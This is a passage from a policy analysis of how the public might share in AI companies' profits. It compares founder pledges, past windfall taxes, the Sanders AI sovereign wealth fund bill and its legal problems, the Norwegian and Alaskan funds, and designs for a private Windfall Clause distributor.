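Founders who pledge to give away most of their wealth can usually change their minds. A general pledge names no recipient who could sue, so a founder who gave less than promised might disappoint admirers and colleagues, but the intended beneficiaries would have no legal right to object. The pledge may also leave the timing open for decades, and a founder who delays keeps the votes that come with the shares. Employees who have already transferred shares to a charity can't take them back, so those donations are far more secure than any pledge.

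Anthropic's stated public purpose has more legal force, although it includes no promise of money to anyone. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so the new investors bought into a company whose charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. This makes it harder for them to argue later that the directors should care only about profit.

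Only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that purpose. In a listed Delaware company, they need at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so many investment funds would qualify. But they would mostly be suing to make the company less profitable. A Delaware company can also change the purpose in its charter, normally with the approval of its board and a majority of the votes. Amodei and six other people together hold just over half of Anthropic's votes. If Anthropic gave up its public purpose, the public would have no claim to compensation. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, had a right to future profits that it could exchange for shares worth $130 billion.

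## Taxes on profits and compulsory share transfers

A tax doesn't require a company's consent, and a company can't cancel it by making a deal with a friendly nonprofit. Governments have taxed windfalls several times, and how well those taxes worked depended largely on what the governments chose to measure.

### Oil, utilities and energy

For most of the 1970s the US government held the price of much American oil below the world price. When President Carter began to lift the controls, oil companies stood to earn far more from wells they had already drilled. Congress enacted a windfall profit tax in April 1980 as part of the political deal to lift the controls.

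Despite its name, the tax depended on the price of oil and hardly at all on profits. For each barrel, the producer paid a percentage of the amount by which the market price exceeded a base price, which rose with inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* puts the average base price of most older oil at $12.81 in 1980, when the world price was $32.37. A major oil company paid 70% of the difference, or about $13.70 a barrel. By 1988 the base price had risen to $19.54 and the world price had fallen to $13.25, so no tax was due.

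Officials had expected the tax to raise $393 billion from 1980 to 1990. It raised $80 billion, and because companies could deduct it from their taxable income, the government gained only about $38 billion overall. In 1987 it raised $15 million instead of the expected $52.5 billion. Most of the shortfall arose because oil prices had fallen, leaving much less of a windfall to tax, but the tax's design also let companies pay less. Rates ran from 22.5% to 70%, depending on the age of the well, the kind of oil and the size of the producer, so a company could gain by producing, or claiming to produce, oil taxed at a lower rate.

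The tax also discouraged drilling. The Congressional Research Service estimated that it cost the country between 320 million and 1,269 million barrels of oil, which is 1.2% to 4.8% of domestic production in a passage that the Tax Foundation quotes. (The report's own summary gives 8.0% as the upper figure, which doesn't fit the number of barrels.)

Congress repealed the tax in August 1988 as part of a trade bill that the House passed by 312 votes to 107. By then the tax was raising almost nothing, but companies and tax officials still had to do the paperwork. The repeal is a bad sign for any AI tax with a threshold as high as the Windfall Clause's. Such a tax might raise nothing for years before anyone needed it, and a tax is easiest to repeal when the government would lose no money.

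Britain's 1997 windfall tax worked more smoothly. The new Labour government argued that its predecessors had sold state-owned utilities too cheaply, and it charged each company 23% of the difference between its sale price and a later value based on up to four years of profits. If the state had sold a company for £1 billion and its profit-based value was £3 billion, the company owed £460 million. The Institute for Government's *Windfall taxes* puts the forecast at £5.2 billion, and the Economics Observatory reports that the tax raised that amount. Under the *Finance (No 2) Act 1997*, companies couldn't deduct the payment from their taxable profits.

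The British formula used only past figures, so a company couldn't lower its bill by producing less or moving its profits. In *The windfall tax*, Chennells concludes that such a tax should be efficient if companies believe the government won't repeat it. She also notes that it didn't directly tax the shareholders who had made the gains. Someone who bought shares cheaply at privatisation and sold them in 1996 paid nothing, while the buyer bore the cost. A late tax on AI companies would likewise miss early investors who had already sold their shares.

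The European Union taxed energy companies in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up prices. According to the World Economic Forum (2022), the levy took at least 33% of the part of a company's 2022 and 2023 profits that was more than 20% above its average since 2018. A company that had averaged €10 billion in profit and then made €20 billion would owe at least 33% of the amount above €12 billion, or €2.64 billion.

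This method suits an established industry with a normal level of profit. An AI developer that lost money throughout the base years has no normal profit to compare against, so the formula would treat nearly all its first profits as a windfall, even though investors had funded years of losses to get them.

A levy on current profits also gives companies a reason to change their plans, and they may doubt that it will end on time. In May 2022 the British government announced a 25% levy on North Sea oil and gas profits that would expire by December 2025. By November it had raised the rate to 35% and moved the end date to 2028.

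### What the Sanders bill would take

Senator Sanders's bill of June 2026, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take shares in companies, which avoids the problem of measuring profit. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, so it would reach AI developers that are still losing money. Under the illustrative Windfall Clause, a company would start to owe money only when its profit reached 600 times that amount.

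The bill counts four activities as AI business: running AI data centres, making chips and other computing equipment for AI, making advanced robots, and developing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that this definition would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX.

Each company would pay a one-time tax of 50% in newly issued shares. Under the bill, the Treasury must hold half of all the shares "immediately after the tax has been paid", so a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 rather than 50. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, interprets the tax the same way.

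| Meaning of "50%" | New shares per 100 old ones | Public stake | Value of the stake in a $1 trillion company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the number of shares before the issue | 50 | 33.3% | $333 billion |
| Half of all shares after the issue (the bill) | 100 | 50% | $500 billion |

Every existing holder's percentage would fall by half. For a company that underpaid, the bill bases the penalty on a 60% stake, which would require 150 new shares for every 100 old ones.

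The tax also applies whenever the company issues more shares. If it issues 20 shares to investors or employees, it must issue another 20 to the public fund, which pays nothing for them. The public stake therefore never falls below half unless the fund sells shares.

The fund would receive shares of every class in proportion, so founders who hold special shares with extra votes would lose half their voting power too. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority but would need one more vote to pass anything. It would also choose as many directors as its votes allowed. The bill goes well beyond the academic proposal behind it, *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz wrote that they did not envision the government receiving a controlling interest. They have since defended the bill.

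A government that owned half of these companies would have mixed motives. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, points out that the government also buys from the companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Schneier on Security warns that public ownership would entangle the public interest with the companies' profits.

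Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and only the AI part would owe the tax. The separated AI company couldn't finance other businesses, share directors with them or belong to a company that did anything else. Ninety days is very short, given that AT&T took about two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

Axios doubts that a large technology company can tell which parts of its business are AI. The public would get half of whatever the company classified as AI, so the company would try to classify its cash, patents and profitable customers as something else.

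### Where $1,000 a person would come from

Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are together worth $14 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion. This is slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

The arithmetic is right, but the fund might not have the cash. Its regular income would be dividends, and technology companies often pay small ones. If the companies paid out 1% of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person. For dividends to cover the full $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because the other shareholders would receive as much as the fund.

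The fund could raise the rest by selling shares. The bill says only that no payment shall *require* a sale, although Axios reports that it forbids such sales. Writers for the LPE Project expect the fund to sell some shares regularly. Each sale would reduce its stake and, eventually, its power over the companies. Congress would also have to approve the spending, so nobody would be automatically entitled to a payment.

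### Is it a tax or a taking?

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must compensate owners for a taking but not for a tax. If the courts ruled that the Sanders bill was a taking, the government would have to pay for the $7 trillion of shares.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), which appeared before the bill's text, argues that the plan is obviously a taking. It reasons that shares are private property, and that seizing part of someone's property, such as half of a house, is still a taking. The Supreme Court found a taking even when New York made a building's owner give up a small part of the roof for a cable box. The post argues that calling the seizure a tax can't change this, because the government could then take people's homes by demanding a tax payable in land. It also stresses that Sanders wants control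 of the companies as well as money.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the government would not confiscate anyone's existing shares, since issuing new ones "simply dilutes their value". This reply is weak because dilution can cost a shareholder as much as confiscation. Their better argument is that every tax takes property without compensation and that the Constitution doesn't require people to pay taxes in cash. Their main precedent is Maryland's oyster-shell tax.

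They admit that shares may differ from shells. Under one reading of a 1998 Supreme Court case, a government demand for fungible assets (ones that are interchangeable, like dollars) is a tax, while a demand for a specific asset is a taking. Investors often treat listed shares as equivalent to cash, but no court has decided whether they are fungible for this purpose. Shares in a private company are harder to treat as fungible, and half the votes in one particular company are harder still, because no other asset gives the same power.

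A 2015 Supreme Court case about raisins is also a problem for the bill. A federal programme made growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The Court held that the government had to pay for the raisins, even though they are about as interchangeable as oyster shells. The bill's defenders can answer that the raisin programme was not a tax.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also quote three signs of a tax from the legal scholar Ari Glogower: it falls on a broad group, it isn't tied to a particular piece of property, and it pays for the general welfare. The bill fits the first and third fairly well, since it covers every company above the threshold and would benefit the whole population. It fits the second poorly, because each company must hand over shares in itself.

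Congress could reduce the risk by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies pay in either cash or non-voting shares. A $1 trillion company facing a 5% tax would owe $50 billion. But tax officials would then have to value every private company, which the bill avoids by requiring a percentage of the shares.

### Is it a direct tax?

Even if the courts accepted that the bill imposes a tax, it might be a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. If Congress wanted to raise $1 trillion this way, Mississippi, with a little under 1% of the population, would have to supply about $9 billion even if it had no AI companies, so a tax on a few companies could not meet this requirement. The rule doesn't apply to income taxes, because of the Sixteenth Amendment, or to excises, which are taxes on activities such as selling alcohol or running a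 certain kind of business.

The bill describes its tax as an excise on AI activity. But once a company passes the threshold, the value of what it owes depends on what the company is worth, not on how much AI it sells. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede in a footnote that their tax could count as an excise but "in economic effect it is likely to be viewed as a property tax". The best support for the bill's defenders may be a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form, even though each company's income determined what it paid.

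Charles and Kathleen Moore owned shares in an Indian company that had kept its profits instead of paying dividends, and a 2017 law taxed them on their portion of those profits. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two, because the company had actually earned income and Congress could treat it as the shareholders' own. The majority declined to decide whether Congress could tax people's holdings, or a rise in their value, without dividing the tax among the states by population.

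Scholars and commentators disagree about what should follow *Moore*. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Where's the line?* criticizes the decision for not drawing the line between an income tax and a direct tax on property. Glogower (2024) wants the Court to return to its older, narrow reading of the direct-tax rule. He argues that a broad reading shields the rich and could block a tax merely because of its label.

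*Moore* provides little support for the Sanders bill, because the bill doesn't tax income. The present Supreme Court would probably strike down the bill as written, on one ground or the other. Congress could still tax AI companies' profits, since an ordinary tax on company profits is clearly constitutional, even at a high rate. Most of the legal risk in the Sanders bill comes from taking ownership and voting rights.

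### Moving abroad or investing less

A company might try to escape the tax by putting a foreign parent on top of its American business. The bill would treat the new parent as American if the old shareholders still owned more than half of it. It would do the same if the managers mainly worked in the United States and the group had at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income there. The bill exempts a company with substantial business in its new home country, so a company could still escape the tax by actually moving its business there.

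A share tax is also less vulnerable than a profit tax to companies moving profits abroad. A company can reduce its American tax bill by reporting its profits in a low-tax country, but half of those profits would still belong to the public fund through its shares.

The bill would do less to stop founders from starting their next company abroad. Its definition of an AI company isn't limited to American companies, but the Treasury would struggle to make a Chinese or French one issue shares to it.

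Weaker investment is a more serious objection. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that the bill would end American leadership in technology. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that a share tax would reduce investment and might slow some projects, but they think AI is profitable enough to keep attracting money and that slower progress would do less harm than AI is already doing. American Action Forum objects for a different reason. It expects companies to use the government's seat on their boards to win contracts and keep out competitors.

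The initial transfer may do less damage than critics suggest because, like the British tax of 1997, it takes value that already exists, and companies can't undo their past investments. Investors would still worry that Congress might require another transfer, and founders of small companies would know they would lose half their shares when revenue passed $200 million. A company just below that line would have a very strong reason to stay below it.

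The rule about later share issues is much worse for investment. Suppose a company has already paid the tax and is worth $1 trillion, so the fund and the private shareholders each own $500 billion. The company then raises $100 billion from new investors to build data centres, which makes it worth $1.1 trillion. The fund still owns half, or $550 billion, and the new investors own $100 billion, which leaves the original private shareholders with $450 billion. They lose $50 billion even though the data centres are worth exactly what they cost.

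For the original shareholders to break even, data centres that cost $100 billion would have to be worth $200 billion. The company would then be worth $1.2 trillion. The fund would take $600 billion and the new investors $100 billion, which would leave the original shareholders with $500 billion, the same as before. Any project worth less than twice its cost would make them poorer if the company paid for it with new shares.

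A profitable company could avoid this by spending its own cash, because the fund would then bear half the cost. Many young AI companies don't have enough cash, and they pay employees partly in shares. Under the bill, $1 million of pay in shares would cost the private shareholders the full $1 million, while the same amount in cash would cost them $500,000.

Congress could fix this fairly easily by requiring the fund to pay for its matching shares, or by letting the fund's stake shrink when the company sells shares to outsiders at a fair price. Either change would make it much easier to defend the claim that the tax falls only once.

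### The polls and the votes

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a late-June survey of 1,690 American adults in which 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans.

Verasight randomly gave some people a version of the question that named Sanders. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* prints that version, which said Sanders wanted a law to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" and asked whether people were for or against it. Of those who got this version, 64% supported the plan, including 48% of Republicans. The version that got 69% support left out his name. If each version went to about half the sample, the overall difference of five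 points could be due to chance.

The poll's wording favours the plan. It describes the benefit to the public but leaves out the lack of compensation, the cost to pension savers and the fact that the president would nominate the people running the fund. Respondents who pictured OpenAI might also answer differently if they knew that the bill covers Amazon and Nvidia. In a campaign, opponents would make sure voters heard all of this. The poll is good evidence that the idea appeals to people in both parties, but weak evidence that 69% would support the bill after a long political fight.

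*An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) says that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". That is roughly true of the general idea. President Trump has said he likes it, and the LPE Project writers report that Sam Altman told Sanders he agreed with some public ownership, though not with 50%. But Trump and Altman soon said the administration was working on a voluntary plan instead.

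The bill is unlikely to pass Congress. It didn't yet have a number when Sanders released its text, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026). If it hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

The November 2026 elections left the biggest obstacle in place, since Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and neither party is close to having that.

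*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, so opponents couldn't block the tax with a filibuster. But Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The tax might qualify, but the forced break-ups and the legal protection for public directors probably wouldn't. A windfall tax that officials expected to raise nothing for ten years might also have trouble qualifying.

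This bill probably has about a 1% chance of becoming law before 2029. Even so, a 1% chance of $7 trillion is worth $70 billion on average, about as much as the shares Anthropic had put into its own fund by November. A smaller tax might do better. If the same companies gave up 5% of their shares, the public would receive about $700 billion, so a 10% chance of passing would be worth the same $70 billion. A smaller tax that took only non-voting shares would also be easier to defend in court and closer to what Trump and Altman say they want.

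### How a statute compares with a contract

A contract needs approval from each company's board, while a statute needs approval from Congress and, in practice, the president. A statute is much harder to get, but once passed it covers every company above the threshold, including those that would never have signed a contract and those not yet founded. It would apply to Nvidia as well as Anthropic. A contract can work better abroad, since foreign companies can sign one voluntarily. The Sanders fund would also pay only Americans.

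The government would also find it far easier to collect than a distributor would, since a distributor would have to rely on the company's own accounts and on the courts. A company pays a share tax by issuing the shares, so nobody has to calculate profits or wait decades for a windfall. The bill overrides any rule in the company's charter that limits the number of shares or requires a vote. Businesses that buy large amounts of AI would have to report their purchases to the tax authorities, so a seller would struggle to hide that its revenue had passed $200 million. The 1980 oil tax had a similar advantage, because refiners usually withheld the tax from their payments to producers and sent it to the government.

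The statute's main weakness is that Congress could repeal it at any time, and the companies would have a great deal of money to spend on lobbying for repeal. The LPE Project writers raise a similar objection to voluntary deals, which they say this administration or the next could unwind without consulting the public. That objection applies to a deal between a company and the government, but much less to a Windfall Clause with an independent distributor, because a new president could not cancel the clause by agreement with the company.

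A share tax should be harder to undo than a tax on yearly profits. If Congress repealed it after the companies had transferred their shares, the fund would still own them, and Congress would have to pass another law to sell them or give them back. Voters who received a cheque from the fund every year would probably object to that. Alaska has run a public fund on oil money for 50 years and still sends residents a yearly dividend, although the dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in the U.S. Senate bill. Revenue from the 1980 oil tax went to the Treasury's general fund, so no group of voters lost a visible payment when Congress repealed that tax.

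## Who holds the money and who decides how it is spent

A tax or a share transfer normally gives the money to a government, while a Windfall Clause gives it to a private distributor. Several governments have run large public funds for decades, but almost entirely for their own citizens. A private distributor could pay people anywhere in the world, but voters would have no say in who runs it.

### Norway

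Norway set up its oil fund in 1990. The state decides who may drill in its waters and taxes oil and gas companies at up to 78%, according to Andrew Leahey, a tax lawyer who wants the United States to treat AI similarly. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reported that the fund held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026. That is well over $2 trillion. Prospect puts the fund's value at more than $390,000 per citizen.

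The Government Pension Fund Global belongs to the Norwegian people, represented by the government and parliament (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026*, 2026). The finance ministry writes the rules, and Norges Bank Investment Management, an arm of the central bank, chooses the investments and votes the shares. It voted on 76,000 proposals in the first half of 2026 (Norges Bank Investment Management, *GPFG half year results 2026*, 2026). The fund invests only outside Norway and generally can't hold more than 10% of the votes in a listed company.

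Norway's government tries to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the fund lasts. Its *Fiscal policy in 2026* shows that officials estimated this return at 4% in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget. The government's *The National Budget 2026* (2025) puts planned spending from the fund at 579 billion kroner, or 2.8% of the fund's value. That is about 100,000 kroner (roughly $10,000) per Norwegian. The money covers the gap between the government's spending and its non-oil income, and none of it is paid out directly to citizens.

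### Alaska

Alaska's fund is much smaller and is famous because it does send cheques. Companies pay the state royalties to extract its minerals, and part of that money has gone into the fund since 1976. The fund was worth $91.9 billion in June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). Six trustees appointed by the governor oversee it, and the corporation's *APFC Governance Manual* requires them to act prudently, loyally and within the law, and to diversify. The trustees and the managers they supervise, rather than the legislature, are therefore responsible for voting the shares.

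Each year Alaska can withdraw 5% of its Permanent Fund's average value over five years. It withdrew $3.8 billion in the year to June 2026. These withdrawals now supply more than 60% of the money the legislature can spend freely, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation.

Very little of this reaches residents directly. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 for each of more than 600,000 people, or about 16% of that year's withdrawal. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed about $3,900, which would have cost around $2.3 billion and drained more than half of the state's main rainy-day fund. Lawmakers preferred the smaller payment. Residents received $1,200 in 2026, but *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that $200 of it came from unexpectedly high oil prices.

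Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund, but a simple majority of legislators can spend the fund's accumulated earnings. In the latest year, they did not approve the estimated $1.5 billion transfer needed to protect the principal from inflation. Alaskans can vote out the people who set their dividend, but they have no right to a particular amount. A beneficiary of a well-drafted Windfall Clause, by contrast, might have a legal claim to the money but no vote.

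### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both funds now grow mainly from investments. Alaska's fund earned $10.1 billion in its latest financial year, about 19 times the $535 million it received in royalties. But both funds began with large, steady payments, which the state was in a strong position to demand because an oil company has to drill where the oil is. An AI company can train its models in another country, and no government owns the ideas, software and talent it uses.

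Leahey argues that the public owns something essential to AI, namely the human knowledge in the books, art and computer code that developers use to train their models. This is a good moral argument for sharing the profits, but it gives a government much less bargaining power than an oil field does. Training also doesn't use up this knowledge, so later generations will still have it. And if the resource is the knowledge of humanity, Americans have no obvious claim to all the proceeds. Leahey's argument supports a global distributor at least as well as the American fund he proposes.

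His proposed tax also needs revision. He would charge AI companies for each of a model's parameters, the numbers a developer adjusts in training. He suggests starting at millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and expects tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model. But at a millionth of a penny, a company would owe only $10,000 for a model with a trillion parameters. A rate high enough to raise substantial revenue would encourage companies to build models with fewer parameters, whether or not those models earned less.

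The other difference is the form of the payment. Norway collected cash and invested it in thousands of companies in other industries. Most AI proposals would start the fund with shares in a few AI companies, some of which still lose money. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026), a scholar of state-owned funds asks what would happen to such a fund if those shares fell. Prospect worries that the public would own part of businesses that spend "billions to collect millions". That is an exaggeration, since the leading developers take in tens of billions of dollars a year, but high revenue doesn't guarantee that the shares are worth their price.

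One reason to keep the AI shares anyway is that they should do best if AI replaces many workers, which is when the public would most need the money. A fund that quickly sold them to buy property and government bonds would be safer in ordinary times but worse insurance against mass unemployment. But if the fund kept them, an AI crash could hurt it and the wider economy at the same time. Selling part of the stake each year would be a reasonable compromise, though it would give up some of the gains if AI succeeded.

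Even a large fund would replace only part of the wages lost to AI. Prospect puts American workers' total pay at almost $12 trillion in 2024. If AI eliminated 5% of that, replacing the lost pay would cost $600 billion a year. Under Norway's rule of spending about 3% of its fund each year, this would require a fund of $20 trillion, nearly three times what Senator Sanders expects his bill to raise.

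### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American, including people who own no shares, a stake in growth driven by AI. The fund would make long-term investments in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Spreading its investments this way would make the fund less dependent on a few developers and capture some of the profits that go to businesses using AI. But OpenAI left the most important question, where the first money would come from, for governments and companies to settle together.

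Anthropic's economic proposals of October 2025 included national funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic grouped its proposals by how severe the disruption might be, and put these funds among the responses to the fastest changes. Waiting could save a government the expense of a programme it might not need, but the shares would probably be far more expensive by the time AI was visibly replacing workers. Buying them then would pay today's owners for the gains the government wanted to share. The government could avoid this by taking the shares through a tax, or by agreeing now on a price for shares it might buy later.

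Neither company's proposal gives anyone a right to be paid. Both are suggestions for governments, so they can't replace a contract unless the companies also bind themselves to contribute.

### When a government owns what it regulates

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it makes a rule that lowers the company's profits. It might therefore delay a safety test, go easy on the company in an antitrust case or keep out foreign competitors. Prospect suggests that OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake could be a cheap way to buy this kind of protection.

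The size of the government's stake matters a great deal because the government already has an interest in the company's profits through the 21% federal corporate tax. Suppose a safety rule lowers a company's taxable profits by $100 billion. The table shows the government's total loss, which is the lost tax plus its share of the lost after-tax profit.

| Government's stake | Lost tax | Lost value of its shares' profit | Total loss |
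|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21 billion | $0 | $21 billion |
| 5% | $21 billion | $4 billion | $25 billion |
| 50% | $21 billion | $39.5 billion | $60.5 billion |

A 5% stake makes the existing conflict only slightly worse, while a 50% stake nearly triples it. The political difference is even larger, because few voters notice a fall in corporate tax revenue but they would notice a smaller cheque. If a fund paid each person $1,000 a year and strict new rules reduced the fund's value by a fifth, the cheque might fall to $800, and any politician who supported the rules would have to explain why.

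Existing state holdings offer suggestive evidence on whether owning shares affects how a government regulates, but it is hard to interpret. Prospect points out that Norway still issues licences for Arctic oil and gas projects, despite its environmental ambitions. But Norway's government earns oil money through taxes as well as its majority stake in the oil company Equinor, so it is hard to tell how much owning shares influences its decisions. Norway's investment fund creates less of a conflict, because it holds small stakes in foreign companies that Norway mostly doesn't regulate. An American fund with large stakes in American AI companies would create a much greater one. The US government's recent stakes in companies such as Intel are too new to settle the question.

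Non-voting shares, a popular remedy, stop officials from using the government's votes to choose a company's managers or steer its contracts to friends. But the government still loses money when the company does, which would give regulators a reason to be lenient.

An independent manager has the same limitation. Norway's arrangement keeps ministers out of individual shareholder votes, but politicians still set the fund's wider rules. Under temporary guidelines, for example, the fund has stopped excluding more companies on ethical grounds, although its manager can still raise concerns with a company, vote against its board or sell its shares because of risk.

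Owning a small share of every business would help more. Suppose a safety rule costs an AI company $100 billion but saves other businesses $150 billion by preventing cyberattacks. A fund that owned 5% of only the AI company would lose $5 billion. If it owned 5% of the other businesses too, it would gain $2.5 billion, and its interests would be closer to the public's. Basing payments on a five-year average, as Alaska does, would also help. If the fund in the earlier example lost a fifth of its value, the first year's $1,000 cheque would fall by only about $40, so voters would have less reason to punish whoever had tightened the rules.

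A private distributor makes no laws, so it can own AI shares without this conflict. But the conflict could partly return if the distributor pays governments, because a government that expected money from a signatory would have a reason to regulate that signatory's products less strictly.

### Three designs for a private distributor

O’Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors and say that the final version could combine them.

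The proposed Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would resemble a large charitable foundation. Experts in fields such as public health and economics would look for projects that did the most good per dollar, and several experts would have to approve each grant. To prevent corruption, the managers would come from different countries and couldn't approve grants that mainly benefited their own. The fund might also cap how much any one country could receive.

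The Windfall Trust would treat every living person as an equal beneficiary and could pay people directly or invest on their behalf. In the example where a firm owes $488 billion in 2060, an equal split among about 10 billion people would give each person roughly $49. That would matter much more to a family living on a few dollars a day than to a typical European, but it wouldn't replace anyone's salary. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that malaria prevention and deworming do more good per dollar than giving cash. Unlike the expert fund, a trust bound to pay everyone equally couldn't choose those programmes.

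Under the third design, the AI for Good Fund, an oversight body would divide the money among teams that used AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, in areas such as health and infrastructure. If a team asked for it, the signatory could supply some of the AI and deduct its value from what it owed. This could save time, but a firm that spent $1 billion running its models might value the service at $10 billion and settle $10 billion of its debt. An independent body would therefore need to set the price.

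The Windfall Trust has a similar weakness. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could buy the firm or some of its assets, and they expect firms to like this because it would return part of the money to their investors. But an inflated price would let the investors take back what the firm had promised to everyone else, so the trustees would have to be very independent to refuse such a deal.

### Who chose these trustees?

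All three designs include more detail on how to stop trustees from stealing than on how to choose them. The firm shouldn't pick the trustees, since they may have to sue it. But if the first trustees picked their own successors, a small group could control hundreds of billions of dollars a year for generations without facing an election.

Some of the safeguards also make trustees harder to hold to account. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest anonymous voting on grants, which would protect trustees from threats and make bribery less reliable. But if a trustee repeatedly approved wasteful projects, nobody outside would know whom to remove. Publishing the votes after a delay would be better, because a threat could no longer change the decision.

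The Windfall Trust would let its beneficiaries take trustees to court, as beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can, but someone due $49 a year has little reason to pay a lawyer. The trust would need an organisation with the money and the duty to sue on behalf of all beneficiaries, such as the "contract plaintiff" that O'Keefe's group would use to supervise the expert fund.

The AI for Good Fund comes closest to an answer, with an oversight body that could include national governments, AI firms, development experts and democratically elected representatives. No single group would control it, and the firms should have no say in whether they had paid enough. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention letting the public elect some or all of the people who decide how to spend a windfall. A worldwide election would be very hard to run, and many governments would try to control the result, so a mixed board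 seems more realistic.

Alaska and Norway do much better on this test, but only for their own people. Norwegian voters can replace the government that supervises their fund, but people in Chad can't, even if the fund owns shares in companies that operate there. A national AI fund would likewise be accountable only to the people it paid, while a private distributor would pay a much larger group that had little power over it. People with no AI company in their country might reasonably prefer getting some money from trustees they didn't choose to getting none from a fund accountable to foreign voters.

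### People in countries without AI companies

If the $488 billion went only to a population the size of the United States today, each person would get about $1,400 a year instead of $49. The larger payments make a national fund easier to sell to voters, but keeping the money in one country would do little for the rest of the world. Under the Windfall Trust, a country of 100 million people would receive almost $5 billion a year even if it had no AI industry.

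*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a computer model of households, a government, businesses and foreign owners to examine what might happen to a country that imports its AI as machines take over more work. Local companies pay a licence fee to the AI's foreign owner, and in the model most of the lasting gains end up in this fee. Because the fee leaves the country, ordinary taxes on company profits, robots or computing collect little of it. In the main case, the fee equals about an eighth of the country's output, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of its capital.

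The importing country has one effective response in the model, which is to tax the money before it leaves. If a British company paid an American developer $100 million for AI, a 10% withholding tax would keep $10 million in Britain. Wossnig's results depend on his assumptions about who owns the technology and how much they can charge, and strong competition among developers would reduce the fee. But the results suggest that a country can get a share of foreign AI profits without a contract. A large market such as the European Union could probably collect a tax like this. A small, poor country would have less bargaining power, because a developer could raise its prices there or leave, so such a country would gain more from a global distributor.

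A distributor could also pay poor countries' governments directly. Revenue from an American tax could reach them only if Congress chose to send it abroad, and legislators rarely do this on a large scale, even when the money would do far more good overseas.

### Buying the shares instead

Instead of relying on taxes or company promises, a public fund could buy AI shares on the stock market. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss one such plan, the Sovereign Automation Fund. A government or nonprofit would buy the shares, pass on the dividends, and give people votes they couldn't sell. The plan would take effect at once, and no company would have to sign anything.

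The most obvious problem with buying shares is the price. On Sanders's figures, a 10% stake in the companies his bill covers would cost $1.4 trillion, and the fund's own buying would push the price higher. Norway's entire fund, built over more than 30 years, could buy only about 15% of those companies. The United States government runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow the money, raise taxes or cut other spending.

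Buying shares at the market price also moves very little of the existing owners' wealth to anyone else. If investors expect large profits, the price already includes them, and the sellers keep that value. The public gains only if the companies do better than investors expected, and loses if they do worse. Buying shares can still be useful as insurance against AI taking people's jobs.

A company's board could also resist by adopting a "poison pill", as Craigslist did against eBay. O'Keefe and colleagues report that these defences often take effect when an investor owns 10% to 15% of the shares, well below what a fund would need to give the world meaningful control. At Alphabet, special voting shares would prevent the fund from gaining control however many ordinary shares it bought. A fund with large stakes in several competing AI companies might also attract an antitrust investigation. Smaller,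 non-voting stakes would avoid most of these obstacles, but the plan would no longer share control.

### Bostrom's case for ordinary shareholding

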